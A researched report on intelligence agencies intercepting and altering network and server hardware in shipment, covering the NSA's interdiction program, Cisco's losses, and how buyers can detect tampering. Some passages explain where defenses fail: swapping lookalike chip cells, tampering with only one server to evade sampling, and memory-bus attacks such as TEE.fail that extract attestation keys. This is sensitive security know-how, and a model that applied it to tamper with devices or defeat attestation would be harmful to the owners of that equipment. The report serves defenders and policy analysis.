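Suspicion of the industry had some basis. According to the 2004 briefing that Maass and Poitras published, the NSA worked with specific American companies to modify their encryption products so that it could exploit them, and American and foreign companies helped the agency break into computer networks. The briefing doesn't name any of these companies. Maass and Poitras connect the work on encryption to a Reuters report that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to use a weak random number generator, a component that produces the unpredictable numbers encryption depends on.

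The briefing also refers to NSA personnel working "under cover" in connection with companies. It is unclear whether they worked for those companies or only visited them under false pretenses. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told The Intercept that he would be surprised if the NSA had placed agents in an American company without at least one senior executive knowing. He assumed that US agencies did this to foreign companies.

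Juniper's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is an accomplice or a victim. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewall software that could give an outsider administrative access. A month later, it promised to stop using other security code, which analysts believed the NSA had developed, according to The Next Web's *Juniper promises to scrap firmware code that granted NSA backdoor access* (2016). Juniper had put this second code in its products, but that doesn't prove that the company knew of any weakness in the code or intended to help the NSA.

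Some companies did secretly help the NSA weaken products, and no outsider can be certain that a particular vendor wasn't one of them. But interdiction isn't good evidence against Cisco, because the NSA would have had much less reason to open Cisco's shipments if the company had been willing to put back doors in its routers.

### How the government answered

In August 2014, three months after his letter to Obama, Chambers told CRN that he knew of no government that had given Cisco assurances about tampering. Techdirt's *Cisco Shipping Hardware To Bogus Addresses To Throw Off NSA Intercept-And-Implant Efforts*, published in March 2015, reported that the letter had still received no direct response.

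The NSA gave a general response when The Intercept asked about supply chain operations and its other secret programs in October 2014. It said it carried out targeted operations against increasingly agile adversaries. It also cited Presidential Policy Directive 28, Obama's rules for signals intelligence, which it said required its policies to "take into account" global trade and the commitment to an open and secure internet. This left the agency free to decide that an interception was worth the damage to trade. Obama issued the directive in January 2014, four months before Chambers wrote to him, so it was not an answer to Cisco.

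In a later post, Cisco supported a campaign to reform US surveillance law and again asked governments to agree on standards of conduct. The main reform that Congress passed, the USA Freedom Act of 2015, ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records but did not cover hardware shipments. In 2017, the White House published its process for deciding whether to tell manufacturers about security flaws, which partly addressed another of Chandler's requests but would not have prevented interdiction.

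The closest thing to an international rule also dates from 2015, when a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, agreed that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains. The norm is voluntary, and neither it nor any public US rule explicitly forbids an intelligence agency from altering one buyer's order.

### Did the disclosures cost Cisco sales?

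Cisco had a lot of foreign business to lose. Stewart wrote on Cisco's blog that customers outside the Americas had provided 39 percent of the company's revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2014. Its sales in China fell, but it is difficult to show how much of the decline was due to the news about interdiction.

| Date | Event or result |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | First stories from Snowden's documents |
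| November 2013 | Cisco expresses concern about overseas sales |
| December 2013 | Der Spiegel describes interdiction and the ANT catalog |
| Quarter reported in May 2014 | Cisco's business in China down 8 percent from a year earlier |
| May 2014 | Greenwald publishes the photographs |
| Fiscal year 2015 | Cisco's revenue in China down 21 percent from the previous year |

The November 2013 warning mentioned in Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* came before the public knew about interdiction. The photographs can't explain the 8 percent fall either, because they were published after that quarter ended in April. The catalog may have contributed to the fall, along with earlier stories about NSA surveillance.

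The 21 percent fall is the best evidence that the photographs did damage, since fiscal 2015 was the first full financial year after their publication. CIO links the fall to the Chinese government, which encouraged buyers to choose local suppliers after the disclosure. But excluding Cisco was also a way for China to build up domestic industry and retaliate for US treatment of its companies. A US congressional report had called the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE national security threats in 2012, and Huawei had since given up trying to sell network equipment in the United States.

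James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said on a panel recorded in the Brookings Institution's *The International Implications of the National Security Agency Leaks* (2014) that Chinese officials had always known about US spying and were eager to exploit Snowden's disclosures for political advantage. If he was right, the photographs gave China a convenient justification for a policy it already had reasons to pursue. They could still have cost Cisco sales by making the policy easier to defend and alarming private buyers who had known less than the government.

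Brazil also reacted to earlier revelations about surveillance, before the photographs came out. Harold Trinkunas, a Latin America specialist at Brookings, told the panel that President Dilma Rousseff had announced plans to increase domestic production of servers and internet equipment.

Independent estimates don't isolate the effect of interdiction. CRN cited a 2013 forecast that Snowden's leaks could cost American cloud computing companies between $22 billion and $180 billion by 2016. CRN attributed the whole range to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute, but the upper figure appears to come from a separate estimate by the research company Forrester. The forecast covered cloud services, not routers, and was made before the news about intercepted shipments.

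Cisco's American resellers noticed little change. One told CRN in August 2014 that he had just spent two days with financial institutions and heard no concerns. Another, who worked mainly with the federal government, said customers were more curious than worried. These customers were the least likely to be NSA targets, so their reactions are weak evidence of how buyers abroad felt. On Cisco's blog, several people who identified themselves as European customers or consultants wrote that they had stopped buying American equipment or were advising clients to avoid it, though angry comments are also a poor measure of sales.

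Cisco probably lost business in China because of the disclosures, and the photographs probably made the loss worse. The 21 percent fall is an upper limit on that year's damage only if Cisco's sales there would otherwise have stayed level. No published figure separates the effect of the photographs from the effects of the earlier leaks or Chinese policy.

### Cisco's position in 2025 and 2026

Cisco appears to hold the same formal position on interdiction that it adopted in May 2014. It last revised its customer advisory in September 2018, when it moved the page to a new web address. The advisory still states that Cisco does not work with any government to weaken its products, and lists tracking, packaging and chips among its protections.

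In 2015, Stewart described shipping to unrelated addresses as an option for customers who were "truly worried," but there is no public confirmation that Cisco still offers it.

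## Can a buyer detect a device altered in transit?

A buyer can detect some alterations but can't prove that a device has none. Checks for altered firmware have improved the most since the leaks, but they work only if the manufacturer prepared the device for them at the factory. An added component that doesn't identify itself to the rest of the machine is much harder to find, and the most thorough search for one destroys the machine.

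### Seals and tracking

A tamper-evident seal tears or leaves a mark when someone opens the box. A broken seal or an unexplained delay in the tracking record is a sign that someone had a chance to install any type of implant, but the buyer can't tell from either one what, if anything, that person did. A buyer who rejected every suspicious delivery would send back a lot of clean equipment.

An intact seal is weak evidence that a device wasn't altered, since the NSA duplicated the original packing in the 2013 case. A seal is harder to fake if the manufacturer separately sends the buyer its number and a close-up photograph, because the intruder then has to copy that particular seal. This helps only if the intruder isn't reading the buyer's email.

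*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only protections that a customer can verify electronically, so it leaves out seals. Its list of threats covers interdiction, since it includes an adversary who "intercepts hardware from legitimate suppliers" and then modifies or replaces it.

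### Looking inside the machine

A buyer who opened the case would see an addition as large as the expansion card that GINSU used, but could easily miss a smaller one. FitzPatrick told The Intercept that a server has hundreds of active components, and an inspector has to know which of them belong there. Visual inspection also can't reveal altered firmware.

X-rays can show parts hidden inside a connector or under a chip. But X-ray tomography and similar forensic methods take days to weeks per device and need special facilities and expert staff, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026). Organizations therefore use them on small samples or on devices they already suspect.

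Electrical measurement is another way to look for added parts. The components on a circuit board share a network of power wiring, and adding, removing or swapping a part slightly changes the network's impedance, its resistance to alternating current. In *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) measured impedance at many frequencies and compared the curves with those of genuine boards. They tested seven commercial boards with seven types of alteration. The method could detect an electrical change about a tenth the size of the change that one of the smallest chip packages would cause.

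This method could detect the physical implants in the ANT catalog, as long as they are attached to the board's power wiring. It doesn't test for changes inside a chip or altered firmware, and when it detects a difference, it doesn't identify the cause. For complete coverage, the tester has to measure every section of the board that runs at its own voltage, and even a BeagleBone, a small single-board computer, has 17 of these.

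#### Imaging the chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested how well an inspector can find changes inside a chip. They used four chips with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. A red team made small changes to the layouts as stand-ins for malicious circuits. A blue team then photographed the manufactured chips with an electron microscope and compared each standard cell in the images, a small block of circuitry that performs one logical operation, with the design files.

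The blue team found every change on the three chips with larger features. Electronics For You reports 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000. The team missed some of the changes on the 28-nanometer chip, which was harder to check because a speck of dirt could spoil the image of a whole row of cells.

Better microscopes would not solve the whole problem. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the images with an improved method and found all the red team's changes. However, in each of the four chips they also found types of cell that do different things but look almost identical in the images. One such pair is a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and a cell that reverses it.

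An attacker who knew about these pairs could choose changes that the red team had not tried. In a simulated 28-nanometer processor, Dorschel and colleagues swapped just two cells, which gave all software the highest privileges. They also found that chip designers can defend against such swaps by avoiding the lookalike cells, which made the 28-nanometer design only 0.013 percent larger.

These results are mainly about tampering at the factory. An interdiction team can replace a chip or add one, but it can't realistically rewire the circuits inside a finished chip. Imaging might expose a replacement chip with extra circuitry, but it destroys the chip, so a buyer can check samples this way but not the chips that will go into service.

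#### Measuring power use

Thummala and colleagues tested a cheaper method that leaves the chip intact. They measured how much power an Atmel microcontroller used while it encrypted data. Microcontrollers are small processors that do jobs such as controlling motors or monitoring batteries. The team made 2,000 recordings with normal firmware and 2,000 with firmware containing four malicious changes. They trained a machine learning model on clean recordings alone, then used it to flag recordings that deviated from the normal pattern.

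With the alarm threshold set to flag 1 percent of clean recordings, the model caught 93.2 percent of the tampered ones. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of clean recordings, it caught 97.1 percent. It did much worse on a subtle change tested by itself, catching 53 percent at the first setting and 70 percent at the second.

The detection rates would probably be lower for a real delivery. The team appears to have loaded both versions of the firmware onto the same chip, so the test did not include the normal variation in power use between chips. One of the four changes was a hidden command that never ran during the encryption task, and the researchers did not expect this kind of screening to detect it. An implant that stays inactive until an operator contacts it would be hard to detect for the same reason.

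False alarms are a serious problem when tampering is rare. Suppose a buyer screens 10,000 chips, one of which is altered, and makes one recording of each. At the 1 percent setting, about 100 clean chips will trigger an alarm. Even if the altered chip triggers one too, only about one flagged chip in a hundred is altered, and the buyer has to send them all for slower tests. Thummala and colleagues propose using the method this way, to decide which chips to send for forensic examination.

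### Comparing firmware with the manufacturer's copy

The most direct way to check for altered firmware is to read the firmware from the chip and compare it with the manufacturer's copy. A program usually does this by comparing hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if any part of the code changes. If the hashes match, the code is almost certainly the manufacturer's. This check could reveal implants such as JETPLOW and DEITYBOUNCE, but only if the program receives the true contents of the chip.

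Detection is difficult to guarantee because a program that checks firmware often has to get its copy from the suspect device itself. An altered device could return a clean copy and keep running the malicious one. An inspector can avoid this problem by connecting separate equipment directly to the memory chip, but must then open every machine and know where all its firmware is stored.

The buyer also needs a correct copy of the exact firmware version for comparison. In the NIST project, Seagate supplied hard drives that could report signed hashes of their firmware. The checking software first sent each drive a random number to include in its signed answer, so an attacker could not replay an old answer from a clean drive. The project team then compared the hashes with values it had received privately. Diamond and colleagues point out that the manufacturer would ideally publish these values.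 Without them, a buyer cannot tell whether the firmware a drive reports is the right one.

Even a perfect match would not rule out an added component such as FIREWALK, which left the server's code alone.

### Roots of trust and attestation

A hardware root of trust is a small, protected part of a device that checks the rest and that the owner has to trust without a further check. It makes firmware comparison more reliable, because the altered firmware no longer reports on itself. The process has four steps:

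1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a unique secret and certifies the identity derived from it.
2. Each time the device starts, the root of trust measures the firmware and settings by calculating their hashes.
3. The root of trust signs these measurements with a key that only this device has.
4. The buyer's system checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

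The signed report is called an attestation. If someone rewrites the firmware during shipping, the measurements change, and the intruder can't sign a false report without the device's key.

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust in data center chips. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia started it in 2022 and published it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center hardware designs. In *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post announcing the latest version, Bryankel (2025) explains that outsiders can examine the design, code and test results. This helps a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer, but the buyer still can't see whether a particular chip matches the published design.

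Caliptra sits inside the chip it protects. According to CHIPS Alliance's technical specification, *Caliptra*, a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass detection by a separate security chip on the motherboard. The designers first meant Caliptra for processors, graphics chips, network cards and solid-state drives. Since version 2.0 they have extended it to hard drives, BMCs, memory modules and power supplies, so it could eventually cover many of the places where an implant can hide. Bryankel reports broad adoption but doesn't list products, so a buyer has to ask which parts of a particular server include it.

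Attestation has several blind spots:

- It "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct," in the words of *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's protections. Genuine firmware with a serious flaw passes.
- Malicious firmware also passes if the manufacturer signed it, whether willingly or because someone stole its signing key.
- The report covers only the parts that the root of trust measures, so an added radio or network tap can escape it.
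- Caliptra's designers exclude attacks that involve opening the chip's package.

#### Attestation for AI accelerators

Nvidia's data center GPUs, which do most of the computing in many AI servers, have their own attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes it as combining a device identity fixed in the hardware with signed measurements of firmware and configuration. This should expose a counterfeit GPU or one with altered firmware.

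A GPU also depends on the server around it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia's confidential computing mode links the two. The server's processor creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory it encrypts so that even the server's administrator can't read it. A remote user then checks two reports, one from the processor about the software in the protected area and one from the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after the checks succeed.

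The server also encrypts data traveling between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs, so an implant on one of these links would copy encrypted data. The encryption could make the implant much less useful without revealing it. Neither report covers the whole server, so a compromised power supply or BMC could go unnoticed.

#### The 2025 attacks on memory

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that undermined this protection: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, an attacker with physical access to the server placed a device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on systems with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked on current Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory.

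The researchers built the TEE.fail equipment for less than $1,000. They wrote on their website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), that the attack let them extract secret keys, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Someone with an attestation key can produce a report that looks genuine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that the problem extends to GPUs because Nvidia's system relies on the processor's protected area. The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside a laboratory.

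The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop this kind of attack. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD planned no fix either, according to The Hacker News. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same answer to researchers who had reported another attack requiring access to the motherboard. But in December 2025 it issued extra protections for a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope, according to its notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

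The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a cloud company with guarded buildings, where an outsider can't easily reach the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) makes this point and adds that properly fixing Battering RAM and TEE.fail requires changes to the processor's memory encryption hardware. But interdiction gives an intruder physical access before the server reaches the building. An intruder who extracted the attestation key then might later be able to fake a clean report. The researchers did not test this scenario, and it would take far more skill than installing DEITYBOUNCE with a USB stick.

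Attestation is still worth using despite these attacks. They are not known to work against Caliptra, which is meant to keep its most important secrets inside the chip rather than in the server's main memory. Someone who opened the case and checked the memory slots might also see a device left between the processor and memory. Chipmakers can also make some physical attacks detectable. After an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD changed its firmware to check the memory for a related trick at startup and include the result in the attestation.

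### Certificates that list a machine's parts

A buyer can't use firmware attestation to detect a swapped drive or network card. To help buyers detect such swaps, manufacturers can supply a platform certificate, a signed list of the components that were in the machine when it left the factory. The NIST project tested this approach with laptops and servers from several companies.

In Dell's version for servers, Dell records each server's parts after assembly and has the server's BMC create a key that stays in protected hardware. Dell then signs a certificate that ties the list of parts to this key. When the server arrives, the buyer runs a Dell program that works offline. The program verifies Dell's signature and checks that the BMC holds the key, so a certificate copied onto another machine would fail. It then compares the parts now in the server with the list and reports any mismatch.

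Intel's system records details such as the serial numbers of memory modules, power supplies and the motherboard. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has a similar tool. A buyer can repeat these checks once the machine is in use. The NIST team connected some of these checks to a security monitoring system that raised an alert when a part or its firmware changed.

A platform certificate is good at revealing a replaced component. It should also reveal an added card that identifies itself to the server. It is poor at revealing the following:

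- a small added part that draws power but never identifies itself, as a hidden radio might
- an original part with altered firmware, unless the buyer checks the firmware separately
- a component that someone altered before the manufacturer made the list

Buyers can also create their own certificates for machines that came without one. This sets a baseline for detecting later changes, but if someone has already altered the machine, the baseline will include the alteration.

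It is unclear how often these tools would catch a skilled intruder. Diamond and colleagues say the evaluation of their prototype was not a "red-team exercise," in which experts attack a system to test it. They therefore have no detection rate to report. They also warn adopters to expect gaps.

The NSA, one of the project's partners, contributed verification software and expertise. The agency has a defensive mission as well as an offensive one, so its participation is not evidence of a hidden weakness. But foreign buyers who worry about the NSA have reason to want independent experts to examine the software. Dell, Intel and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied their own tools for the server checks.

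### Watching for the beacon

If checks on delivery miss an implant, the buyer may still notice it when it contacts its operator. A network monitoring system records which machines open outside connections, where they connect and how much they send. It can flag a destination that a machine has no reason to contact. This method can expose firmware, software and hardware implants because it looks for the implant's traffic, wherever the implant sits in the device.

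The method works best on a machine with few legitimate connections. If a server should communicate with only five others, the owner can block everything else and investigate every blocked attempt. The same approach could also help limit the data that leaves an AI data center. The method works poorly on an internet backbone. The equipment in Damascus carried much of Syria's traffic, so a beacon's brief connection to an ordinary-looking address would have been very hard to pick out.

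The monitor has to be separate from the equipment it monitors, since a compromised router could omit its own beacon from its records. It also has to run for a long time, because the Syrian beacon took several months to call back and a two-week trial would have missed it. A network monitor can't detect radio signals, so to find an implant like those in the COTTONMOUTH series, the buyer would need to search for unexpected radio transmissions, which might last only seconds.

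### How many machines should a buyer inspect?

Electronic checks are quick enough to run on every machine, but a buyer can take apart only a sample. Suppose an intruder has altered *k* servers in a delivery of *N*. The buyer picks *n* servers at random, and each inspection of an altered server has a probability *d* of finding the alteration. The chance that the buyer both picks a particular altered server and finds the alteration is *dn/N*, so the chance of missing it is 1 − *dn/N*. The chance of missing all *k* is about (1 − *dn/N*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about:

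1 − (1 − *dn/N*)^*k*

The table gives results for a delivery of 10,000 servers.

| Servers altered | Servers inspected | Chance that an inspection succeeds | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100% | 5% |
| 20 | 500 | 100% | 64% |
| 1 | 500 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 500 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 1,400 | 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 100% | 95% |

Selective tampering greatly favors the attacker. Altering one server instead of twenty cuts the risk of discovery from 64 percent to 5 percent. One may be enough if it provides a way into the rest of the network. The buyer would have to inspect almost the whole delivery to have a 95 percent chance of finding that server. If inspection destroys the servers, only 500 would be left to use.

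The 40 percent figure also assumes that each inspection succeeds or fails independently. That is doubtful if all twenty servers have the same implant, because a method that can't detect it in one server won't detect it in the others. If there is a 50 percent chance that the method can detect this type of implant at all, the chance of finding one falls to half of 64 percent, or 32 percent. Using two different methods on the sample may therefore be better than using one method on a larger sample.

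The odds of detection are better for small orders. A buyer of ten routers can examine them all, at least with methods that leave them usable. A buyer who inspects only a sample should choose it after delivery and keep the choice secret. In the 2013 case the NSA hacked the computers of people involved in the purchase, and an intruder with that access could read an inspection plan and alter only the machines the plan left out.

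### The missing reference machine

Most of these methods compare a suspect device with a good one. FitzPatrick told The Intercept that only in-depth destructive testing against a "gold standard" reference could confirm that a server is clean, and that defining the standard is "difficult to impossible." Manufacturers use parts from different suppliers in the same model and revise their firmware, so two unaltered machines may differ. A buyer also can't easily know that the reference machine is unaltered.

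Researchers have only partial answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a board straight from the manufacturer as the reference, or taking one board apart to establish what is on it, and allowing for normal variation between boards. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) investigates whether circuit boards can be verified without a reference board. Attestation and platform certificates replace the reference machine with the manufacturer's signed records, so the buyer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and factory instead.

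FitzPatrick's objection applies most strongly to tampering at the factory, where every available machine might contain the same malicious part. Interdiction affects one order, so a buyer could get the same model through an unrelated company and compare the two. The same intruder very probably would not have altered the second machine. It would not be a perfect gold standard, but an unexplained difference would be worth investigating. The comparison is easier with a common router than with a large custom-built server that few sellers stock.

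Weaver proposes building computers in which only the central processor has to be trustworthy, which would reduce the number of parts a buyer has to verify. If the processor encrypts everything it sends out and checks everything it receives, a malicious motherboard can't secretly read or change the data. The buyer could then concentrate the expensive tests on one chip. Weaver told The Intercept that the US government buys enough computers that its purchasing rules could plausibly lead to such machines within a couple of years.

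The 2025 research shows that current servers are far from that goal. Weaver would like to stop trusting memory, among other parts, yet a cheap device beside the memory was enough to defeat the processor's protections. AI servers also have to trust more parts, because their GPUs must work on unencrypted data. Nvidia's encrypted links follow the same logic as Weaver's proposal, but they extend the trusted core to every GPU in the system.

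Even perfect encryption in the processor would protect against spying better than against sabotage. The US intelligence agencies' internal wiki warned that a compromised power supply could damage the motherboard or start a fire, and encryption would not prevent either.

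## Who else can do this, and has it happened to AI hardware?

The NSA is the only agency whose own published records describe an interdiction. Other states have very probably tampered with equipment in other ways, and several could probably carry out an interdiction, but the public evidence about them is thinner and comes largely from other countries' intelligence agencies. No one has publicly confirmed a case of AI hardware arriving with a spying implant, but US authorities have reportedly hidden location trackers in shipments of AI servers.

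### What US intelligence agencies wrote about other states

Snowden's documents include US assessments of what other countries could do to supply chains. The Intercept reviewed these assessments in 2019, and the most specific ones concern two American allies.

According to the US agencies' internal wiki, France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, began delivering computers and fax equipment to Senegal's security services in 2002 and by 2004 could read everything the machines processed. The claim came from a cooperative source with "indirect access," who was probably passing on what someone else knew. The DGSE declined to comment. If the account is accurate, France supplied the equipment itself, so it didn't need to intercept a shipment.

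The same wiki page states that by 2005 Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had set up a few front companies to gain access to the supply chain for computer components. The Americans learned this in an official exchange between intelligence services, so the claim is more reliable than an informant's story. But the page names no target, and it describes what the BND "would use" the companies for, so it may record a plan. Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, a German author who specializes in the BND, told The Intercept that the agency had used front companies since the 1950s, usually a small firm founded by one employee for a single operation. A front company that sold or shipped equipment could alter it without diverting a package.

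The US agencies were more worried about China and Russia but had less to report. A 2009 National Intelligence Estimate, which represents the joint judgment of all US intelligence agencies, called the two countries "the greatest cyber threats." It stated that Russia was able to conduct supply chain operations and that China was conducting "insider access, close access ..." The word "probably" applies only to the last item, so the agencies were less sure about China's supply chain operations than about the other three. A 2012 version of a wiki page states that Russia "has experience with supply chain operations," but the published passage gives no example.

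The evidence about firmware is better. Another wiki page from 2012 appears to describe malicious BIOS code that US agencies had found, some of it from China's People's Liberation Army and some from a Russian source code-named MAKERSMARK. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought China's ability to exploit the BIOS was "a qualitative leap forward." So both countries could probably write the kind of implant that makes up much of the ANT catalog. The published passages don't explain how the code reached its victims, and it could have arrived over the internet.

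The NSA was also concerned about Huawei. A top secret briefing discussed TAT-14, a transatlantic cable that carried defense industry communications between New Jersey and Denmark. Mitsubishi had won the contract for a 2008 upgrade and passed the work to Huawei, which installed one of its own routers. The NSA hacked Huawei's internal communications to look for links to the Chinese military, but the news reports that revealed the hack cited no evidence that the agency had found any. The briefing is good evidence that the NSA feared what Huawei's equipment could do, but it doesn't indicate that anyone had altered the router.

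In the 2009 estimate, the agencies had "high confidence" that globalization was increasing the potential for hidden tampering, but only "moderate confidence" that some of it would happen during manufacturing. They acknowledged "considerable uncertainty" about the whole assessment. One outside reviewer, a former executive at a maker of communications hardware, urged them to look harder at China, whose government had deep influence over its electronics manufacturers. The reviewer described an opportunity for tampering but reported no incident.

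In 2011 the Defense Department warned that US reliance on foreign suppliers gave adversaries chances to "subvert and interdict" supply chains at every stage from design to disposal. This warning is the closest thing in the published papers to an accusation of interdiction against another country, but it too describes only what adversaries could do. The papers also can't show what any of these countries has learned to do since 2013.

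### Bloomberg's 2018 report on Supermicro

The best-known allegation against China concerns tampering at the factory. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden chips on server motherboards sold by Supermicro, a Californian company. According to Fortune's same-day summary (2018), the operatives had supposedly added the chips during manufacturing in China, disguised as signal conditioning couplers, so that spies could contact the servers remotely and alter their operating systems. Security testers reportedly found the chips while checking Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources, one of whom said almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon.

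The denials were unusually specific. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips or "hardware manipulations" in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was not under a gag order. It suggested that Bloomberg had confused the story with an infected software driver that Apple had found on one Supermicro server in a lab in 2016. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said staff had searched emails and records of data centers, finances and shipments, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story*.

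Steve Schmidt, chief information security officer of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that Amazon had never found modified hardware in Elemental's systems or its own. He said that the only outside security report Amazon had commissioned on Elemental identified no modified hardware, and that Bloomberg had never seen the report.

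US officials also disputed the story. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies and cited its British counterpart, according to Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms’ China hack denials* (2018). A later statement by Supermicro (2021) quotes the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, as saying "we've seen no evidence" of manipulation, and the NSA as saying it was "befuddled."

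The companies' denials are more persuasive than the government's. An intelligence agency might want to protect a secret investigation, and an official who has seen no evidence may not have been told about it. Apple and Amazon could have declined to comment, but they made detailed statements that could have exposed them to lawsuits if false. Apple also said it was not under a gag order, which would have been the most obvious explanation for a forced denial. It is therefore very unlikely that either company found the chips Bloomberg described.

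### The 2021 sequel

In February 2021, Bloomberg published a broader story, *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021). It drew on interviews with more than 50 people and argued that the 2018 report had captured only part of a longer series of events. The story described several incidents, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Alleged incident | Alteration | Best public support | Response |
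|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo laptops used by US forces in Iraq, 2008 | Added chip | Court testimony by the manager of a Marine network center | Lenovo did not know of the testimony |
| Pentagon's Supermicro servers, 2010 | Hidden code in the BIOS | Six unnamed former officials | NSA "cannot confirm" it |
| Intel's network, 2014 | Malware downloaded from Supermicro's update site | Intel confirmed a problem on two systems | Supermicro could not verify Intel's question |
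| Supermicro motherboards, reported from 2014 to 2018 | Added chips | Named people who received warnings or heard about the analysis | Supermicro never found any |

The Intel incident is the best confirmed. Intel's investigators concluded that the hackers had used a supplier's website to deliver malware to a server already in use, so it wasn't a hardware attack.

The Lenovo case is the only one with public testimony. Lee Chieffalo, who managed a network center near Fallujah, told a US court in 2010 that a chip on the laptops' motherboards had recorded data and sent it to China. Three former officials confirmed this to Bloomberg. No forensic report is public, and Chieffalo did not say in the quoted testimony who had examined the chips. Lenovo said it could not tell whether third-party interference had caused any security concerns, which leaves open the possibility that someone tampered with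 the laptops after they left its factories.

The Pentagon case would be the most serious if it is true. According to the former officials, thousands of servers were sending information about themselves and their network to China. Investigators found the same code in Supermicro servers made in different factories on different dates, which suggested that someone had inserted it at the design stage. US leaders decided to leave the implant in place and study it. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the incident to Bloomberg, and no named person has described it from direct knowledge.

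Robertson and Riley did find named sources for the added chips. Mukul Kumar, former security chief at the chip designer Altera, said he was warned at a 2015 briefing about a chip that was "calling home" to China. Mike Quinn, a former Cisco and Microsoft executive, described a similar warning from Air Force officials. Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, had heard about the chips from a colleague. Mike Janke, an investor, said two security companies he advised had analyzed tampered boards for the FBI.

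None of these four men said he had examined a board himself. Their accounts make it likely that US officials warned some companies about Supermicro, but can't show that the warnings were correct. In *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) quoted the security researcher Matt Tait, who complained of "third- and fourth-hand sourcing." Hackett also pointed out that Bloomberg did not try to support its earlier claims about Apple and Amazon.

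Experts who had doubted the 2018 story disagreed about the new one. In 2018 Schneier argued that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, the public would already have seen a photograph. After the new story he wrote, "I seem to have been wrong" (Schneier, in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*). He added in the comments that he knew independently that the Defense Department considered the threat real and was funding research on it. That is a good reason to take supply chain attacks seriously, but it is weak evidence about Supermicro. Nicholas Weaver replied that he would not believe Bloomberg's reporting on the subject until other news organizations confirmed it.

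Readers of the same post raised technical objections. Quinn had said that the chip "was blended into the trace on a multilayered board." A trace is a thin copper path that carries a signal, and one reader pointed out that a chip needs connections to more than one. Another suggested that investigators had found malicious code in a BIOS chip, and that people retelling the story had turned this into a malicious chip. This is speculation, but it would explain why officials issued warnings and nobody has shown the hardware.

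Bloomberg had not retracted the 2018 story when its follow-up appeared. As of late 2026, nobody has publicly presented a tampered Supermicro board, a photograph of one, or a forensic report. The claims about Apple and Amazon are probably false, and the claim that other customers received hardware with added chips is unproven. The account of the Pentagon's BIOS code is more plausible because US agencies already believed China had mastered the technique it describes.

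In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a Supermicro cofounder and two other people over an alleged scheme to send about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer*). The cofounder has pleaded not guilty, and one of the others has pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says it was a victim. The case concerns where the servers went, and Gerut reports no allegation that anyone altered them.

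### Apple's suspicion about its shipments

A suspected case reported in 2016 is closer to what the NSA did. The technology news site The Information reported that Apple had long suspected unknown third parties of intercepting its servers during shipping and adding chips and firmware. *Apple May Be Worried a Secret Security Threat Lurks in Its Servers* (Hackett, 2016) repeated the account. At one point, Apple assigned people to photograph motherboards and write down why each chip was supposed to be there.

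The sourcing is weak. The claim came from one unnamed person, and Hackett's article repeated it without a second source. Apple declined to comment. The report describes a suspicion and identifies no altered server, date or suspect. Greenwald had published the photographs of an NSA load station two years earlier, so Apple had good reason to worry even if it had found nothing.

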